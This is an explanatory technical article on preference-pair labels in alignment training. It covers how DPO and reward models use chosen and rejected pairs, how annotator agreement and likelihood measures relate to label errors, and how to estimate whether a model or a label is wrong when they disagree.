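# Telling mislabeled preference pairs apart from hard but correct ones in alignment training

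## What is a preference pair, and in what ways can it be hard or wrong?

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, in which the one somebody judged better is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Companies that build language models collect tens of thousands of these pairs. They train a model on them after it has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing (pretraining) and to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Pairs are useful at this point because people can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

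Some preference labels are wrong. Others are right but the model fails to learn them, and many are for pairs on which reasonable people disagree. All three cases can produce the same symptom, a model that favors the response marked as worse. Training harder on such a pair helps if the label is right but does harm if it is wrong.

### Where the labels come from

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowd workers for the AI company Anthropic chatted with a language model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. Workers could also say how strongly they preferred it. The team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. It did not screen workers by the quality of their labels or expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers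 often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Every two responses in a ranking make a pair, so a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

Later datasets replaced crowd workers with either language models or specialists, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Some, such as UltraFeedback, used GPT-4 as the judge. This is cheap, but the labels contain GPT-4's errors, including a known bias towards its own style of answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used specialists: people with relevant degrees for science questions, working programmers for code, and fluent speakers for other languages. Three to five of them rated each pair on a scale from the first response being "much better"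 to the second being "much better".

### How a pair trains a model

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score, or reward, r. With r_w for the chosen response and r_l for the rejected one,

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The model thus expects some judgments to go against the better response, and more of them when the two are close.

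In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model to produce these scores by minimizing −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all pairs. They then train the language model (the "policy") with reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty scaled by β keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form: its probability for a response is the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving for r gives

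r = β log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π is the policy's probability for the response and π_ref the reference model's. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the DPO margin, m:

m = β × [(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)) − (log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected))]

The second bracket is the reference margin, which measures how much the reference model already favored the chosen response. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m), so training increases m.

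The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by β and a weight of σ(−m). The policy and reference model are identical at the start, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, however the reference model ranked it. If m rises to 3, the weight falls to about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect on training. If m falls to −3 because other pairs train the model in the opposite direction, the weight rises to about 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues intended this, since it focuses training on the pairs the model gets wrong. But the formula treats every label as correct, so a wrong label that the rest of the data contradicts gets the same extra weight.

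β is easiest to think of as the strength of the tie to the reference model. With β at 0.1, the policy's log-probability margin has to grow by 30 before m reaches 3. With β at 0.01 it has to grow by 300, so the policy can travel much further before a pair's weight fades.

### Mislabeled, hard but correct, and contested pairs

A mislabeled pair is one whose label careful judges with enough information would reverse. For example, the prompt might be "How many days did February have in 2023?", with "29, because 2023 was a leap year" chosen and "28" rejected. The annotator may have misclicked or believed the false explanation. A dataset's flip rate is the share of its pairs that are mislabeled. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) treats a dataset as a mixture of reliable and low-quality data, and counts a pair as low-quality if its label is wrong or if its prompt or responses are poor.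 The share of low-quality data can therefore be larger than the flip rate.

A hard but correct pair has a label that careful judges would uphold, but the model ranks it wrongly or learns it late. Suppose the prompt is "A shop cut a price by 20% and then raised it by 20%. Is it back where it started?" The chosen response is "No, it is now 4% lower." The rejected response is three fluent paragraphs arguing that the two changes cancel out. A model that has learned to associate length and polish with quality will prefer the rejected response.

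Bai and colleagues describe a pair in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. The response labeled better admits to not knowing and suggests a search, while the other gives a detailed answer with mistakes, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). Their preference model strongly favored the detailed answer. Researchers had written both responses by hand, so the pair was unlike the model's training data, which may explain part of the failure. The label also assumes that an honest "I don't know" is better than a mostly useful answer with errors, and not every user would agree.

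A preference pair is contested when informed annotators disagree about which response is better or find the two equal. For "Write a birthday message for my boss", one response might be a warm joke and the other two formal sentences. Either label would correctly reflect somebody's taste. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from Anthropic's data that is closer to a tie. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Across ten reward models trained on the same data, the average difference in reward between the two responses was almost exactly zero.

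### What "hard" means depends on the paper

Researchers use "hard" or "difficult" for at least three properties of a pair, so two papers' results about hard pairs may concern quite different pairs.

Some papers call a pair hard when its two responses are close in quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) ranks the UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the scores that a language model gave the two responses. In one of the easiest pairs, the prompt asks for the reply "OK", and the response "OK" scored 10 while a chattier one scored 2. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also looks for small gaps, but between the rewards that a DPO-trained model implicitly assigns. That gap reflects the model's uncertainty, which may differ from a judge's. Pairs with a small quality gap are the most likely to have disputed labels.

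In a second usage, a difficult pair is one with high loss when held out of training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and measured the DPO loss on the other, then averaged over three such splits. A pair is difficult in this sense if models trained on thousands of other pairs still get it wrong.

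Third, a pair can be hard because the reference model ranks it wrongly. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. They prove that if the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's DPO loss has fallen to −log σ(βc). Every pair starts at a loss of about 0.69. With β at 0.1 and c at 20, the loss must fall to about 0.13, and a larger c requires a lower loss. A developer can compute this threshold before any preference training.

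These measures can give opposite results for the same pair. Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old how vaccines work", the chosen response is a clear 200-word explanation, and the rejected one is "I don't know". The quality gap is enormous. But a model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each word, so the long answer will almost certainly get the lower probability, and the reference model will rank the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues note this effect of length. The held-out loss may still be low, because the DPO loss measures improvement over the reference model, and other pairs easily teach a model to shift from refusals towards answers. Conversely, two birthday messages can be nearly equal in quality, yet the reference model may happen to rank them as the annotator did.

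A pair can be hard in any of these senses without being mislabeled. To test whether hard pairs were mislabeled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest held-out loss. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. The test is crude, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would fix that quarter and break the rest. They also ran it on the cleaner of their two datasets, which presumably had fewer errors. Still, the result is evidence against the view that most of the hardest pairs are labeled backwards.

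### How often people agree

Two agreement rates from 2022 are often cited. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The sample had only about 320 comparisons, and they suspected it was an unlucky one because their preference model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. OpenAI's screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill.

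Newer figures mostly fall in the same range, even with more qualified judges. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work from their own occupations, typically spending over an hour on each comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The team had kept only the two best reports for each question, so close calls were common. In *TaP* (2025), humans agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 sampled prompts, while AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

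How the task is worded also affects how often annotators agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they were asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

People do not reliably agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and a second verdict of "about the same" would count as a change. Still, a single "slightly better" label seems to be weak evidence of even that person's own preference.

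Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets. It is usually measured as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. HelpSteer3 has a κ of 0.890, but Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA calculated this after keeping only the three most similar judgments for each pair and removing pairs on which even those three differed widely. In its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar cleaning. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which used individual annotations, reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref. Removing dissenting judgments raises κ whether or not the remaining labels are right.

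### Why disagreement is not a flip rate

Labelers can disagree because of mistakes or differences of opinion, so 72.6% agreement doesn't mean that 27.4% of labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeler misses it with probability e, independently of the others. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is (1 − e)² + e². If agreement is 72.6%, e is about 16%. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes but opinion on some pairs is evenly split. Two labelers agree on half of those pairs and on all the others, so 72.6% agreement means that about 55% of pairs are contested, even though no labels are wrong.

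Annotators can also agree on a wrong label if most of them believe the same confidently stated falsehood. The agreement of over 90% among AI judges calls for particular caution, because models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

Majority voting also complicates the comparison. The labels from Lv and colleagues are majority votes, and their counts imply that an individual expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time, partly because the expert's own vote counted toward it. That is higher than the 71.4% they treat as a practical upper bound for any model trained on those labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

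Chen and colleagues point out that most preference datasets have only one rater per pair or include only the combined verdict. We can't tell from one vote whether 55% or 99% of annotators would prefer the response. The plain DPO loss treats both cases alike and keeps rewarding a larger margin.

In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Many of the disagreements were probably errors, where one reader had missed something, although colleagues who discuss a comparison may also defer to each other.

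## What does it measure when a model favors the rejected response?

Researchers measure a model's preference between two responses in at least five different ways. These measures can rank the same pair differently, so a finding that a model favors the rejected response means little unless the reader knows which one they used.

| Signal | How to compute it | What affects it besides quality |
|---|---|---|
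| Raw log-probability | Add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response | Length, common wording, the style of the training text |
| Length-normalized log-probability | Divide that sum by the number of tokens | Common wording, style |
| DPO margin | Subtract the reference margin from the policy's log-probability margin and multiply by β | What other pairs have taught the policy so far |
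| Reward model score | Train a separate model on labeled pairs and compare its scores for the two responses | Wrong labels in its training data, biases of the language model underneath |
| Judgment | Ask a model which response is better, or whether each one is correct | The wording of the question, the judge's own biases |

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of −1.2. The totals are −200 and −60, so the reference margin is −140 and the pair is pessimistic. The same model favors the chosen response if we compare averages instead. The DPO margin is zero before training, whatever the totals are. A reward model or a judge could favor either response, since neither uses these log-probabilities.

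### Likelihood measures how expected a text is

A language model's log-probability for a response measures how likely the model is to produce that exact string of words after the prompt. This likelihood depends partly on the response's quality, but also on several things that have little to do with quality.

Length is often the largest of these factors, because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example from Anthropic's data. A user who has been asking about VPN services decides to check a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph on how to compare providers, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Pythia 2.8B, a small open research model, gave the rejected response a log-probability 457.6 higher than the chosen one.

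Dividing a response's log-probability by its length removes the crudest part of the problem. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) use this average as the reward in *SimPO*, a variant of DPO with no reference model. When they left out the division, the trained model wrote longer and worse text. But a long, repetitive answer can still have a high average because its later words are easy to predict. Chen and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalized distribution, so the average may not describe what the model would write.

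Neither version corrects for how common a phrase is. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, where a question asks for the name of a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right, but a model will give "heart attack" a higher probability because people use it more.

They derive a correction from an idealized speaker who never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. Let V be the speaker's probability that an answer is correct, G its probability of giving that answer when asked for a correct one, and G′ its probability of giving it when asked for an incorrect one. Then

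log(V / (1 − V)) = log G − log G′ + log r

where r compares how readily the speaker would pick that wording in the two situations. If wording habits are the same in both, r is 1 and the last term vanishes. Subtracting log G′ then cancels the advantage that common phrases have. A cheaper version subtracts the log-probability of the answer with no prompt at all.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on sets of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts, using Google's open Gemma models. The figures below are the percent chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 50. The corrected column shows the result from whichever of the two corrections did better on each task.

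| Task and model | Raw log-probability | Corrected | Same model asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (Gemma 2 9B) | 57.5 | 81.0 | 78.4 |
| Python exercises (Gemma 4 31B) | 65.7 | 72.9 | 90.8 |
| Naming members of a category (Gemma 2 9B) | 66.9 | 81.2 | 94.9 |

A model can therefore give a wrong answer the higher probability and still mark it as wrong when asked. On one prompt requiring an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, raw log-probability did worse than guessing, at 43. Some short, generic emails with too few placeholders had higher log-probabilities than emails that followed the instruction.

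The gap may be smaller in ordinary preference data. The team wrote the variable names in every correct Python solution in capitals to test answers that are correct but unlikely, which puts raw log-probability at a disadvantage. They also left out model-task combinations where judging scored 65 or lower. Their tasks have right and wrong answers, which many preference pairs lack.

*RankAlign* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported a correlation of 0.764 between the two kinds of score for Gemma 2 2B on a category task. That figure pools answers to many different questions, whereas a preference pair compares two answers to one question. Rodriguez and colleagues measured the correlation within single prompts on a similar task and found 0.315 for the larger Gemma 2 9B.

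### Reference models rank most preference data poorly

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how often log-probabilities agree with preference labels. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset and scored them with 14 open models, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 2. Four had already undergone preference training. The table gives the lowest and highest ranking accuracy among the 14.

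| Dataset | Raw | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data (test pairs) | 45.5% to 46.7% | 49.5% to 52.9% |
| Alpaca Farm (validation pairs, without ties) | 39.1% to 42.1% | 49.8% to 55.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, from Reddit votes (test pairs) | 23.1% to 24.8% | 40.6% to 45.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 65.9% to 79.6% | 56.6% to 95.1% |

Favoring the rejected response is not a reliable sign of a wrong label. Models do it on about three quarters of the Reddit pairs, but dividing scores by length raises accuracy there by around 20 points without changing any labels. Raw accuracy also stays almost the same as models get stronger, while a measure of quality ought to improve. On the Anthropic test pairs, it is 46.0% for GPT-2, from 2019, and 45.8% for Mistral 7B.

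Synthetic Instruct is the exception, so likelihood can be useful on some datasets. Its usefulness presumably depends on how a dataset's makers produced the two responses. The much lower figures for UltraFeedback, 1.2% to 1.8% raw, are not comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues required a model to put four responses in exactly the right order, which guessing would achieve about 4% of the time.

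Newer models do only a little better. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses, labeled by a reward model. It estimates that even the policy with the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model would favor the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. This is almost the same as the share of pessimistic pairs, where the reference model itself favors the rejected response, because the reward gap adds only 0.20 on average to the log-probability margin, while reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.69. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs remain pessimistic even when the reference model has already been aligned through preference training.

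Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. When they measured its margins on the original pairs, the share of pessimistic pairs had risen to 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1%, respectively. The labels had not changed, so the extra disagreement came entirely from what the model had learned to imitate. Chen and colleagues instead fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen responses, and ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. They did not find this surprising, because the models were never trained on which of two responses was better.

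### The first DPO loss is the same for every pair

The reference margin shows which response the model favored before DPO training. In the standard setup, a pair's loss at the start of training can't measure how strongly the model disagrees with the label, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Every DPO margin is therefore 0 and every loss is log 2 (0.693), whether the pair's reference margin is −140 or +140. Sorting a dataset by this loss would sort it by rounding error, plus any randomness in how the software runs the model. The losses do differ after a few updates, but they then reflect how the first batches moved the policy. Computing the reference margin takes no extra model runs, since the DPO loss needs the same log-probabilities.

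The rule fails when the policy and the reference are different models. In their main experiments, for instance, Yuan and colleagues use a reference that has already had preference training. The first DPO margin then measures how the two models differ on the pair, but it still doesn't show which response either one favors.

SimPO's initial loss does depend on the starting model, because there is no reference model to cancel it out. The loss is −log σ(β × (average for chosen − average for rejected) − γ), where γ is a target margin. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the pair with averages of −1.0 and −1.2 starts at a loss of 1.04, and would start at 1.62 if its label were reversed. So whether a high initial loss is informative about a pair can depend on the training method.

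### A low loss can hide a wrong ranking

Once training is under way, the DPO loss measures progress from the reference model's starting point. The loss threshold that Chen and colleagues proved for a correct ranking follows directly from the definition of m. The reference margin is −c, where c is again the log-probability advantage that the reference model gives the rejected response. Let d be the policy's current log-probability margin, log π(chosen) − log π(rejected). Then

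m = β(d + c)

The policy ranks the pair correctly when d is at least zero, which is the same as m being at least βc. Since the loss −log σ(m) falls as m rises, the ranking is correct exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc) = log(1 + e^(−βc))

With β at 0.1, raising c from 20 to 50 lowers the loss required to correct the ranking from 0.127 to 0.0067, which is about a hundredth of the starting loss. A c of 50 is not unusual, since it is slightly more than one standard deviation of the reference margins that Yang and colleagues measured. For the VPN pair, where c is 457.6, the same β would require a loss of about 10⁻²⁰, so ordinary training will never correct the ranking.

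The threshold also depends on β, so losses from runs with different values of β are not comparable. With β at 0.01, the loss on the pair with c at 50 only has to fall to 0.474. That doesn't make the pair easy, because the policy's log-probability margin still has to move by 50.

If the reference model instead favors the chosen response by 20, c is −20, and with β at 0.1 the policy ranks the pair correctly as long as the loss is below 2.13. A pair with a loss of 1.5 can therefore be ranked correctly while another with a loss of 0.2 is ranked incorrectly. Discarding high-loss pairs may remove quite different parts of a dataset than discarding wrongly ranked pairs.

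Chen and colleagues then observed this in training by running DPO on Anthropic's data with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three seeds each, and following 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss kept falling even on pairs that stayed wrongly ranked. At the point of lowest validation loss, where people normally stop training, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

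The four finished preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, showed the same pattern, ranking fewer than 60% of the validation and test pairs in the common datasets correctly. Zephyr's DPO training used UltraFeedback, yet the share of four-way rankings it got exactly right rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%, which is three more examples in the sample of 1,000.

Some wrong rankings would remain even after perfect training. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, and the training data contains their true proportions, the best policy under the DPO objective has

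d = −c + (1/β) × log(α / (1 − α))

Suppose 75% of raters prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1. The second term is then about 11, so the optimal policy still ranks a pair with c at 20 incorrectly. If 95% prefer the chosen response, the term is about 29 and the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly. A policy that gives the rejected response the higher probability may therefore be optimal for a contested pair. This explains only a small part of the shortfall. On Alpaca Farm, which has several human votes per pair, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically give raw accuracies of 93% to 99%, but the actual figures were 40% to 42%.

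Later experiments with newer models have found somewhat higher accuracy, but the mismatch remains. Yuan and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, and it gave the chosen response the higher log-probability in 55.9% of evaluation pairs. Meng and colleagues found that DPO rewards and average log-probabilities ranked the two responses the same way in only about half of the training pairs. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current models, but the algebra still applies because it doesn't depend on model size.

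A rising DPO margin does not guarantee that the chosen response has become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the probabilities of both responses can fall together. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response drops from −100 to −110 during training, while that of the rejected one drops from −90 to −130. The difference between them has shifted by 30 in favor of the chosen response, so with β at 0.1 the DPO margin is 3 and the loss is below 0.05. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but it is over 20,000 times less likely to write the chosen response than it was before training.

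This is why the "reward accuracy" in many DPO training logs needs careful interpretation. It counts the pairs with a positive m, where the policy has moved toward the label since training began, whereas ranking accuracy counts the pairs with a positive d. For a pessimistic pair, m becomes positive first, and d may never become positive.

### Reward models and judges are not fully independent witnesses

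A trained reward model avoids the length penalty built into summed log-probabilities because it learns to produce one score for a whole response. It can still learn to favor long answers if the responses labeled as preferred in its training data tend to be longer. If that data included the pair in question, the model may have memorized the label, so its agreement is weak evidence that the label is right, and its disagreement would be more informative.

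Reward models also retain some of the preferences of the language models they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest. A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

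Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama group ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked words about relationships higher. The effect was medium-sized. The same split appeared in the log-probabilities of smaller Gemma and Llama models, including versions without instruction training. These tests used single words, so they don't measure how often an inherited bias would change which of two full-length answers a reward model prefers. But they do show that part of a reward model's score can come from the likelihoods it was supposed to improve on. Averaging several reward models reduces the random differences between them but can't remove a bias they all inherited.

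Asking a model to judge responses gives the most direct answer, and in the tests by Rodriguez and colleagues it usually separated right from wrong better than likelihood did. On the Python exercises, Gemma 4 31B had a score of 90.8 when the team ranked responses by how much probability it gave to "yes" over "no", but an accuracy of only 71.4% when they took the likelier of the two as its verdict. For a preference pair, it may therefore be better to compare the two responses' "yes" scores than to count a yes or no for each.

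If a reference model, a reward model built on it and the same model acting as judge all favor the rejected response, that is stronger evidence of a mislabeled pair than a negative reference margin alone. It is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models, because these three started from the same pretraining and can make the same mistakes as a result.

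## When the model and the label disagree, which is more likely to be wrong?

When a model and a label disagree about a pair that has a right answer, the one that is less accurate on pairs of that kind is more likely to be wrong. This is usually the model if it is weak and the labels were made carefully, and usually the label if it was made carelessly and the model is strong. Their accuracy is hard to measure, though, because developers rarely have trustworthy answers to check them against.

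### If the errors are independent

Let ε be the flip rate and q the model's accuracy, the share of pairs on which it favors the response that careful judges would favor. The model's preference can come from any of the signals described above, such as a reward model's scores or a judge's verdict, and each signal has its own q. Assume for now that every pair has a right answer and that the model is equally likely to err whether the label is right or wrong.

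The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that the label is wrong and the model right is εq. The probability that the label is right and the model wrong is (1 − ε)(1 − q). So

P(label wrong | disagreement) = εq / (εq + (1 − ε)(1 − q))

In a set of 1,000 pairs with a flip rate of 0.2, 200 labels are wrong and 800 are right. A model with q = 0.55, barely better than guessing, disagrees with 110 of the wrong labels and 360 of the right ones, so the label is wrong in 23% of its disagreements. With q = 0.95, the model disagrees with 190 wrong labels and 40 right ones, and the label is wrong in 83% of its disagreements.

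The label is the likelier culprit when εq is greater than (1 − ε)(1 − q). The right-hand side multiplies out to 1 − ε − q + εq, and the εq on each side cancels, which leaves

q > 1 − ε

The labels have accuracy 1 − ε, so the model has to be more accurate than the labels. The table gives the chance that the label is wrong for other combinations.

| Flip rate | q = 0.55 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.95 |
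|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 21% | 31% | 50% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 37% | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 50% | 63% | 79% | 89% |

A poor model's disagreement is still weak evidence against a label, as long as q is above 0.5. In the first example, it raises the chance of a wrong label from 20% to 23%. If q is below 0.5, a disagreement is evidence that the label is right. q can fall below 0.5 when the model scores responses by summed log-probabilities, which penalize long responses, and the better response in the dataset is usually the longer one.

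A second label from an independent annotator helps a lot. With a flip rate of 0.2 and q at 0.95, the chance that the first label is wrong rises from 83% to 95% if the second annotator agrees with the model, and falls to 54% if they agree with the first annotator.

Contested pairs complicate the comparison because they have no right answer, so neither the model nor the label is wrong about them. Suppose 30% of pairs are contested, and the model and the label each pick a side at random on those. On the rest, let the flip rate be 0.1 and q be 0.9. Then 23% of all disagreements concern mislabeled pairs and 23% concern hard but correct ones, so the model and the label are equally likely to be wrong. The other 54% concern contested pairs.

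### The model's accuracy is hard to measure

A developer can easily count how often the model agrees with the labels, but this isn't q, because some of the labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the agreement rate a is (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q), and solving for q gives

q = (a − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a model agrees with 74% of the labels. If the flip rate is 0.2, the model's accuracy q is 0.9 and the label is wrong in 69% of disagreements. If the flip rate is 0.1, q is 0.8 and the label is wrong in 31% of disagreements. So the same agreement rate can support opposite conclusions, and the usual evidence on flip rates isn't precise enough to tell 0.1 from 0.2.

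An average for the whole dataset can also mislead. If half the pairs are arithmetic questions with q = 0.95 and half are poems with q = 0.55, the average q is 0.75. With a flip rate of 0.2 throughout, the label is wrong in 43% of all disagreements, but in 83% of those on arithmetic and 23% of those on poems. A single policy for every disagreement would therefore handle one of the two groups badly.

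Accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over reliably to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on the labels of six datasets about helpfulness or harmlessness. Each small model then labeled more pairs from its own dataset, and a larger model trained on those labels. On test pairs from the same dataset, the larger models came within 1.0 percentage point, on average, of a ceiling set by training on the dataset's original labels. On other datasets about the same broad quality, they fell 6.4 points short. The small models' labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points. The rest came from the change of dataset and would have appeared even with the original labels.

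Some of that drop may reflect differences in what each dataset's annotators were looking for rather than mistakes. But a developer deciding whether to trust a reward model over a new set of labels would probably overestimate q by using the model's score on its home benchmark.

### Shared biases

Models and annotators often make the same mistakes. For example, both may overrate long answers, especially if the model is a reward model trained on those annotators' labels. Their errors are then not independent, so the estimate of q from the agreement rate can be badly wrong.

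Suppose annotators mislabel 200 of 1,000 pairs and a reward model ranks 300 wrongly. If the errors were independent, about 60 pairs would be in both groups. Suppose instead that 150 pairs are in both groups, because the worse response in each is longer and both the annotators and the model preferred it for its length. That leaves 50 pairs on which only the label is wrong and 150 on which only the model is wrong, so the label is wrong in 25% of the disagreements.

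The developer sees only that the model agrees with 800 of the 1,000 labels. With a flip rate of 0.2, the formula above gives a q of 1, so the developer would conclude that the model is perfect and that all 200 disagreements are labeling errors. Reversing those labels would correct 50 pairs but mislabel 150 that were already correct.

The rule that q must exceed 1 − ε still holds when the model and the label share errors, provided q is the model's true accuracy. Shared errors produce no disagreement, so they reduce the label's count and the model's count by the same number. Whichever of the two makes more mistakes overall is therefore also wrong in more of the disagreements. Shared errors do change the percentages and how many wrong labels can be found. In this example, 150 of the 200 wrong labels never cause a disagreement, so no method that looks only for disagreements will find them.

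The model and the annotators can also have opposite biases. Summed log-probability favors short responses, so if annotators favor long ones, the model and the annotators will rarely make the same mistake. They will disagree more often than if their errors were independent, and the chance that the label is wrong will be closer to 50%.

### How much one annotation can reveal

Some cases would stay unresolved even if a developer knew exactly how strongly people prefer one response to the other. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), which develops a training method that gives each pair its own reliability weight, proves a limit of this kind. Let d be the true margin of a pair, so that an honest annotator picks the first response with probability σ(d). The recorded label either keeps the honest annotator's choice or reverses it, and both are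 equally likely beforehand.

The best available test is to call the label reversed if it points against d. This fails whenever the honest annotator happened to pick the less popular response. If nothing reversed the label, the test then raises a false alarm, and if something did, the test misses it. Either way, the probability of error is

1 − σ(|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The last column of the table uses a more realistic starting point, in which only 20% of labels are reversed.

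| Size of d | Honest annotators who pick the more popular response | Error of the best test, equal priors | Chance that a label pointing against d is reversed, if 20% of all labels are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 65% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.8% | 93% |

With a 20% flip rate and d at 1, it is better not to test the labels, because trusting every label would be wrong 20% of the time, while reversing every label that disagrees with d would be wrong 27% of the time. The two strategies have the same error rate when d is about 1.4.

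Typical margins may not be much larger than this. If every pair had the same margin and honest differences were the only source of disagreement, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's screened labelers would correspond to a d of about 1.6, where the best test is wrong 16% of the time. Margins vary, so some pairs would be much easier to check and others nearly impossible.

Finding every reversed label in a dataset is much harder. Luo and colleagues show that it is possible with near certainty if all margins are somewhat larger than log n, where n is the number of pairs (for 60,000 pairs, log n is about 11). If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, the chance of finding every reversed label with any method falls to zero as the dataset grows. This part of the proof assumes that half of all labels are reversed, which is much worse than in real data. Still, there is reason to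 doubt any claim that a method can clean a dataset perfectly from one vote per pair.

"Reversed" has a narrower meaning here than "mislabeled" does elsewhere. When d is 1, 27% of honest annotators pick the less popular response, and their choices are recorded correctly. A developer who only wanted labels to match the majority could determine the right label from d alone. But nobody knows the true d, and a trained model's margin is an estimate that depends partly on the same labels, so real tests do worse than the table.

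### When experts decided who was right

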